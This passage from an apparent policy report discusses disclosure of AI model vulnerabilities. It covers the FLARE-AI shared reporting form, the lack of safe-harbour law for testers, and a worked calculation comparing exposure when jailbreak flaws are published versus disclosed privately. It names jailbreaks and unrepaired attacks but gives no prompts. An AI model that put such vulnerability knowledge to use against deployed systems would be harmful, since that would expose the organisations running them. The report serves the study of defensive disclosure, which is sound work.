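Longpre and colleagues built a shared form called FLARE-AI that can send one report to several developers, coordinators and incident databases. They consulted 49 experts and found that reporters wanted a short form, while recipients needed details such as the model version and how the reporter had accessed it. The form therefore has only six required fields and shows further questions based on earlier answers. A reporter who does not trust the recipients can download the finished report without sending it.

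Some evidence, such as sexual images of children generated by a model, is illegal to possess whatever the tester's intentions. Only one of the 12 existing systems gave guidance on this. A shared form can include a warning not to attach such material, but it cannot give people legal protection.

Adoption has been uneven. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have channels for security reports. They helped develop FLARE-AI, as did Hugging Face and two established coordinators of software vulnerabilities, CERT and MITRE. In June 2026 the shared form was still an early demonstration, although some organisations had committed to receiving reports from it. Legal protection has made less visible progress. In January 2026 *Frontier AI Auditing* treated legislation as still to come, and no American law giving AI testers a general safe harbour appears to have passed by early December.

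Formal incident reporting would not cover most of what these researchers find. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes formal notices about qualifying incidents from the ongoing exchange of safety knowledge. A jailbreak that has not yet harmed anyone would usually fall under the ongoing exchange, so whether it is shared depends mostly on goodwill.

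### Whether publication helps defenders more

People who favour publication often argue that attackers will find the flaws anyway. This is truer of some information, such as attack success rates, than of other information. A criminal can measure a public model's weaknesses by attacking it, with little effort and without having to explain the method to anyone. Hospitals and ministries usually lack the staff to do the same. Publishing an attack success rate therefore tells attackers little they could not find out themselves, but it can change which model a buyer chooses.

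Publication also gives developers a reason to spend money on safeguards, and it lets outsiders catch mistakes in the tests.

The best argument for secrecy is that developers cannot repair language models as completely as ordinary software. A programmer can often remove a bug, but a model trained to resist one attack may still be vulnerable to a variation. The original attack may also work on a rival's model, so publishing it after one company's repair could expose another company's customers. People who downloaded a model may also never install the repaired version.

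A simple calculation shows how much depends on those last users. Suppose that 100 organisations run an agent with the same flaw and two criminal groups know about it. If nobody publishes or repairs the flaw, each group can attack every organisation for a year. Counting one group's ability to attack one organisation for one day as a unit of exposure, the total is

2 × 100 × 365 = 73,000.

Now suppose that publication raises the number of groups to 20, and that 90 organisations repair their agents after a week. The total becomes

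20 × 100 × 7 + 20 × 10 × 358 = 85,600.

Publication has increased exposure, almost entirely because ten organisations never made the repair. If only five fail to make it, total exposure is 49,800, and publication reduces it by about a third.

Coordinated disclosure works much better when one developer controls every copy of the model. If the developer learns of the flaw privately and repairs it in 30 days, the exposure is 2 × 100 × 30 = 6,000, and publishing afterwards adds little unless the attack works on other products. This favours publishing repaired flaws in closed models in full, once other affected developers have had time to act. The case for withholding the exact attack is much stronger for open-weight models.

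The calculation concerns a working attack, but officials could have published most of the results they withheld without including one. A ministry that read about Llama's failures in Gujarati could have tested its own copy in the languages its citizens use, without seeing any of the prompts from Arlington.
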